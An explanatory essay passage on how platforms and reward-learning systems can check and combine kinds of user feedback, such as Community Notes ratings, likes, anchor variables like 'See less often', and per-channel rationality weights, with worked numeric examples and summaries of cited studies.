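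They reply that in practice it has produced high-quality notes on contentious political and health topics. Several people can write notes on the same post, so the formula can select the least polarizing of several equally accurate ones. A contributor could rewrite A without the irritating words, which would move its leaning closer to zero without lowering its quality. Twitter also chose to miss some good notes to avoid showing bad ones, which is sensible if a partisan note would make half the readers stop trusting the system.

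The number of hidden notes is weak evidence for either side. Columbia Journalism Review attributes hidden notes to disagreement among raters, but the R Street Institute finds that most notes never receive enough ratings, so a hidden note isn't necessarily one that raters disagreed about. The simulations by Truong and colleagues are better evidence of suppression because the researchers knew which notes were helpful, though the share of helpful notes they found suppressed depends on how realistic their simulated raters were.

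The reply works less well for popular errors. If people on the left and the right share a false belief, both sides could support a note that repeats it and reject one that corrects it. The formula would count the shared error as quality, because it removes only the part of a rating on which the two sides differ. Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a note isn't merely partisan, but its accuracy needs a separate check. The absence of a note under a post on X doesn't show that the post is true either, since corrections may be unrated, divisive or late.

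## How can several kinds of feedback be checked and combined?

Having an expert check one Community Note takes far more work than collecting another hundred volunteer ratings. Platforms face a similar trade-off with feeds. A careful rating might take a minute of someone's time and a like almost none, but two careful ratings can be more informative than any number of likes.

Suppose a platform wants to estimate how much Nora values gardening posts. We can measure its error by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the truth. Each like has a random error with a variance of 4, and all her likes share a bias with a variance of 1, perhaps because most of the gardening posts she sees come from friends. A careful rating has no bias and a random error with a variance of 2. These numbers are only illustrative. The average of n likes then has an error variance of

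1 + 4/n.

| Evidence | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 1 like | 5 |
| 4 likes | 2 |
| 100 likes | 1.04 |
| 1,000,000 likes | 1.000004 |
| 1 careful rating | 2 |
| 2 careful ratings | 1 |

Four likes are as good as one careful rating, but a million likes are still slightly worse than two.

The likes are still worth using. The best average of independent estimates weights each one by 1 divided by its variance. With 100 likes and two careful ratings, the average like and the average rating get almost equal weight, and the error variance falls to 0.51, about half that of either alone. A platform that overlooked the bias would put the variance of the average like at 0.04 and give it 25 times as much weight as the average rating. It would calculate a final error variance of about 0.04, when the true value was 0.96.

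Averaging several biased channels can also reduce their bias. If Nora's likes, comments and viewing time each had a bias with a variance of 1, and the three biases were unrelated, averaging the channels would cut the variance of the bias to a third. But if loyalty to a party pushed all three in the same direction, averaging them would not reduce that bias.

### Does a like mean the same thing from everyone?

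A platform can look for bias by asking a random sample of users to rate some posts carefully, and then checking which of those posts they liked. Suppose it does this for two groups of users, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of highly rated posts that users like | 60% | 30% |
| Share of other posts that users like | 40% | 10% |
| Overall share of likes, if users value half the posts | 50% | 20% |
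| Chance that a user values a post she has liked | 60% | 75% |

Both groups value half of the posts they see, but Group B gives fewer likes, and each of its likes is better evidence that the user values the post. A platform that only counted likes would treat Group B as caring less about its favourite posts and rank them too low.

Likes have what survey researchers call *measurement invariance* if two people who value a post equally are equally likely to like it, whichever group they belong to. When this property fails, the platform can use separate rates of liking for each group, or for each person once they have rated enough posts.

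Small failures are hard to detect without a large sample. If the two groups liked 30% and 35% of the posts they rated highly, the gap would be only 1.5 times its standard error with 400 such posts from each group, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 from each group, it would be about three times.

The comparison is also valid only if the careful ratings mean the same thing in both groups. In the Facebook audit, Agan and colleagues found that Black participants tended to give higher ratings than other participants. They may have enjoyed their feeds more, or they may have used the scale more generously. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings around that person's average. This suited their comparison of posts within one person's feed, but it would remove any real difference in how much people enjoyed their feeds overall.

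Researchers can correct for differences in how groups use a rating scale by having everyone rate the same short description of another person's experience, such as watching a dull video and learning to fix a tap from it. If one group rates it two points higher than the other, researchers can subtract two points from that group's other ratings. This works only if both groups see the described experience in the same way.

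People's standards can also change over time, for example as the robot they are rating improves. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train simulated robots on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and let these categories change during training to allow for such shifts. Their method uses only the order of the categories, so it doesn't assume that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the next one, but it doesn't make one person's "good" equal to another's. In tests with human raters on two tasks, results varied substantially between participants.

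### Inferring value from one trusted response

A platform without careful ratings might still have one type of user response whose meaning it trusts. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) use such a response, which they call an *anchor variable*, to infer what the others mean. They tested this on Twitter's recommended notifications, using data from millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that users never press it on notifications they value. They considered likes a poor anchor because people also used them to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

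Under that assumption, every press of the button comes from someone who didn't value the notification. Suppose people press it on 4% of the unwanted notifications they click on, but on only 0.28% of the notifications they reply to. Since 0.28 / 4 = 0.07, about 7% of the notifications that drew replies were unwanted, and users valued the other 93%. The rates are invented, but the figure for replies matches the one from the paper's model.

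The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else a user has done, she is more likely to press the button when she doesn't value the notification.
- Pressing the button doesn't affect her other responses. This is plausible because it is usually the last thing she does.
- A press is equally good evidence whether or not she clicked on the notification first.

The platform also needs the 4%, which it can't observe because it doesn't know which notifications were unwanted. To estimate such rates, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that an algorithm chose with ones that Twitter sent at random. They assumed that users valued half of the chosen notifications and none of the random ones.

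Suppose people click on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. Unwanted notifications then have a click rate of 7%, and valued ones must have a rate of 13% for the chosen ones to average 10%. So people value 65% of the chosen notifications they click on, and the other 35% are unwanted. If they press "See less often" on 1.4% of all these clicked notifications, that is 4% of the unwanted ones.

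This step is fragile because its result depends on how many of the random notifications users valued. If they had valued a fifth of them, the same click rates would imply that they valued 75% of what they clicked on. Milli and colleagues call the approach a rough heuristic and point out that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may attract more of them without sending anything more valuable.

The answers also depended heavily on the connections the researchers assumed between responses. They represented these with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others, and compared three versions. In the simplest, the responses were unrelated once value was fixed. Another included technical requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying. The full version added arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often", because people often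 look at a tweet before deciding they don't want more like it.

The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each response. The starting probability was 50%.

| Response | Unrelated responses | Technical requirements only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Following a link | 0% | 32% | 84% |
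| Replying | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0% | 25% | 95% |

The zeros in the first column stand for negative probabilities, which are impossible, so the assumptions behind that version were wrong. The invented rates show why the second version also failed. Suppose people press "See less often" on 2% of all unwanted notifications, but on 4% of the unwanted ones they click on. A model that uses 2% for both would calculate that 1.4 / 2 = 70% of clicked notifications are unwanted, and would treat a click as evidence against value.

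The full version also learned how responses work in combination. A long session in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from her phone's home screen, but only 64% if she had clicked it while already in the app. A formula that adds a fixed weight for each response can't make that distinction.

However, the researchers arrived at the full version after seeing that the others gave implausible answers, so its plausible answers are only weak evidence that it is right. The 93% for replies is particularly doubtful because the later audit of X found that people tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. Angry replies from someone who never presses "See less often" make replying look like a sign of value. Notifications may differ from the main feed in this respect, but Milli and colleagues did not compare their estimates with survey answers.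 They recommend making that comparison, studying why people respond as they do, and watching whether more users complain or leave once the platform ranks by the estimates.

### Correcting clicks for haste

Agan and colleagues, whose experiments linked hurried choices to group bias, propose two corrections to a platform's existing ranking. In one, the platform uses a small survey to ask some users how much they want to see particular posts, and trains a model to predict the gap between their answers and their clicks. It then adds the predicted gap to every post's score.

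Suppose the platform converts clicks to a scale from 0 to 10. Posts by people outside the user's religion average 5.0 on that scale, but surveyed users rate them 5.6 on average, and there is no gap for other posts. The platform would add 0.6 to every post by someone outside the user's religion, so a post with a score of 7.1 would rise to 7.7.

Meta predicts survey answers directly for its Reels videos, but estimating a simple gap takes less data. If the gaps for individual posts typically differ from the average gap by 2 points, 400 answers give an estimate of the average with a standard error of 0.1. The platform still uses clicks to compare one gardening post with another. It doesn't have to decide in advance which groups matter, because the model can use any recorded feature that predicts a gap.

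The correction treats the survey answers as true, so any errors in them carry over. If people exaggerated how much they want to see serious news, the platform would show them more of it than they want. The correction also adjusts all posts with the same recorded features by the same amount, including posts on which users showed no bias.

The other correction compares a hasty behaviour with a slower one. Agan and colleagues asked 576 adults how carefully they considered various actions on social media, streaming services and Amazon. The answers varied widely, even between actions on the same platform. If people show less bias when they think longer, a platform could extend the trend to estimate what they would do without bias.

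Suppose that, without bias, the log-odds of Nora responding to an out-group post would be 1.0 (log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and 1.0 corresponds to a probability of 73%). The platform observes 0.7 for her hasty behaviour and 0.9 for her slower one. If r is the hasty bias divided by the slower bias, then

unbiased log-odds = 0.9 + (0.9 − 0.7) / (r − 1).

| Assumed ratio of hasty to slower bias (r) | Estimated log-odds without bias |
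|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 (true ratio) | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.95 |
| Slower behaviour has no bias | 0.9 |

The two observations are consistent with any value of 0.9 or more. A survey about how carefully people act can suggest that r is more than 1, but not whether it is 2 or 5. In Agan and colleagues' formula, bias is a percentage discount on a post's value, so knowing the difference between the two discounts would also be enough, but the platform can't observe that either.

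It could estimate r from a sample of careful ratings, but the second correction would then depend on the same evidence as the first. Agan and colleagues treat the survey method as a special case of the second correction, where the slower behaviour is a survey answer that is assumed to be unbiased.

Extending the trend also assumes that bias is the only difference between the two behaviours. People comment on far fewer posts than they click on, whoever wrote them, so the platform would first have to subtract the gap between clicks and comments that it finds on own-group posts. A slower response also isn't always closer to what people value. Replying takes longer than liking, but on X likes were the better guide, so extending the trend from likes through replies would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

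### Treating each response as a choice

A platform needs a way to relate hides, likes, comments and ratings to the same values before it can combine them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer one, developed for robots, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every response as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Each option leads to an outcome, and people are more likely to choose options with better outcomes, as in the noisy-choice formula.

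When someone switches off a robot, she chooses between pressing the button, which makes the robot stand still, and leaving it alone, which lets it carry on with its plan. Her choice is evidence that she preferred the first outcome, so the robot can learn to avoid similar plans in future.

The options a person rejected can also clarify what she meant. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Jeon and colleagues also cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot for doing better or worse than they expected. If people use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons the same way, the same decent answer could get a thumbs-down when it comes from an assistant that usually does better and a thumbs-up when it comes from a weaker one.

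In Nora's feed, the options include doing nothing. If she hides a post, she has chosen hiding over scrolling past, which suggests she wants fewer posts like it. If she scrolls past, she may have decided against hiding it, or she may never have noticed the hide button. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system can draw worse conclusions if it is wrong about which options a person considered.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. Once each kind has its own formula, combining them is a matter of multiplication:

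P(all responses | values) = P(response 1 | values, β₁) × P(response 2 | values, β₂) × …

The β for each channel describes how reliably people choose the better option when they use it.

### How much to trust each channel

Suppose Nora values either gardening videos or kitchen videos one unit more than the other, and the platform assigns each possibility equal probability. While scrolling, she taps a kitchen video instead of a gardening one three times. Later, after some thought, she picks a gardening video over a kitchen one. Each choice multiplies the odds that she prefers the chosen subject by e^β. If β is 0.4 for taps and 2 for considered choices, a tap multiplies the odds by about 1.5 and a considered choice by about 7.4.

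| β for taps | β for considered choices | Probability that she values gardening more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% |

The first row uses the correct values. If the platform used a β of 1 for everything, it would reach the opposite conclusion. If it treated her taps as being as reliable as her considered choices, it would assign that opposite conclusion a probability close to 1.

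*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this problem in simulations and with feedback from real people. Overestimating people's rationality sometimes severely damaged what the system learned. Fitting β to data for each kind of feedback worked better than using a default value, even when people's mistakes were systematic. The study also found that when people perform a task very badly, their comparisons between attempts are more informative than their demonstrations, in which they show the system what to do, even if β is the same for both.

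Researchers can fit β on tasks with a known goal, but people may be more careful in those tasks than when they scroll their feeds, so the estimate may not apply to their feeds.

Choosing the right β for each channel doesn't remove a shared bias, such as Nora's politeness if the same friend made all three kitchen videos. Lowering β for taps to 0.1 would only delay the error, since 30 such taps would still multiply the odds by about 20. The platform would do better to treat her politeness as a separate unknown and estimate it with an anchor.

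### Tests with simulated people

A system can also use the same formulas to choose which kind of feedback to request next, by calculating how much information each kind is expected to provide and allowing for the time it would take. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the system had little information, and comparisons were better later for refining what it had learned.

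*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in small grid worlds, where a simulated robot moves between squares. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most wrong answers about the goal, because each demonstration implies the path shown is better than many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones.

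Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one setting can still leave a person's goals unclear. If every video Nora could choose lasted ten minutes, her choices would never show whether she prefers shorter ones. They therefore wrote software that picks informative settings before it picks questions. In layouts the robot had not seen during training, its losses were zero in one grid world and close to zero in another. With the same budget, picking questions at random led to larger losses.

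In the world with lava, the robot learned more from randomly picked emergency stops than from randomly picked comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. However, the teacher in these experiments was a simulated expert who knew the right goal and made no mistakes.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combined comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, using a separate formula for each. In its scoring, random behaviour gets 0 and a system trained on the true goal gets about 100. In a grid world with a cliff, learning from all four kinds of feedback together scored 100. Training a separate model on each kind and averaging the models scored 55, partly because the models used different scales.

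The researchers then made one channel at a time less reliable than the system assumed. In two grid worlds, the combined system kept at least 90% of its score when the faulty channel was comparisons, ratings or stops. With faulty demonstrations, it kept 38% in one world and 50% in the other. Systems that learned from the faulty channel alone kept between 10% and 79%. Combining channels can therefore protect against a faulty channel, unless the system depends heavily on it.

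More kinds of feedback didn't always help. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount of feedback, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid worlds. In more complex control tasks, mixtures did at least as well as the best single kind. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) also found that combining kinds of feedback often helped. Their method can learn from bad demonstrations as well as good ones, and it beat the usual practice of training on demonstrations and then on comparisons.

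Both studies used computer-generated feedback instead of feedback from people. Baur and colleagues note that real people may have systematic biases that their simulations lack. Their tests of faulty channels also don't cover a bias like party loyalty, which could push Nora's likes, comments and ratings in the same direction. The good results with one faulty channel depended on the other channels being reliable.

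### Choosing weights for clicks, likes and comments

Many platforms, including X, combine behaviours more simply, by predicting each one and adding up the weighted predictions. According to a New York Times report cited by Agan and colleagues, TikTok's formula included predicted likes, comments and viewing time.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) treats the choice of weights for different behaviours as a balance between value, strategy and noise. Value concerns how faithfully a behaviour reflects what users care about. Strategy concerns how people who make posts respond to the weights, since they can manipulate some behaviours more easily than others. Noise concerns how accurately the platform can measure or predict a behaviour.

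A simple case shows why the most faithful behaviour doesn't always deserve the largest weight. Suppose each signal equals

a × value + error,

where a measures how strongly the behaviour depends on value. If the errors are random and unrelated, the best weights are proportional to a divided by the variance of the error. Take a "more like this" button with an a of 1 and an error variance of 4, because few people press it and the platform finds it hard to predict. Likes have an a of 0.5 and an error variance of 1.

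| Signal | a | Error variance | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More like this" | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Like, after video makers start asking for likes | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |

At first, likes should get twice the weight of the button, even though they track value only half as closely. Once video makers start asking for likes, likes should get half the button's weight. Even that may be too much, because the same people may ask in every video, giving their videos an advantage that more data won't remove.

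The weight given to a signal can go out of date even if nobody manipulates the signal. Milli and colleagues point out that when Twitter started playing videos automatically, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence that the user valued it. A platform could detect such a change by collecting careful ratings from a new random sample of users every month and checking whether people still spend more time on videos they rate highly. If they don't, the platform should lower the weight on viewing time, even if total viewing time is rising.
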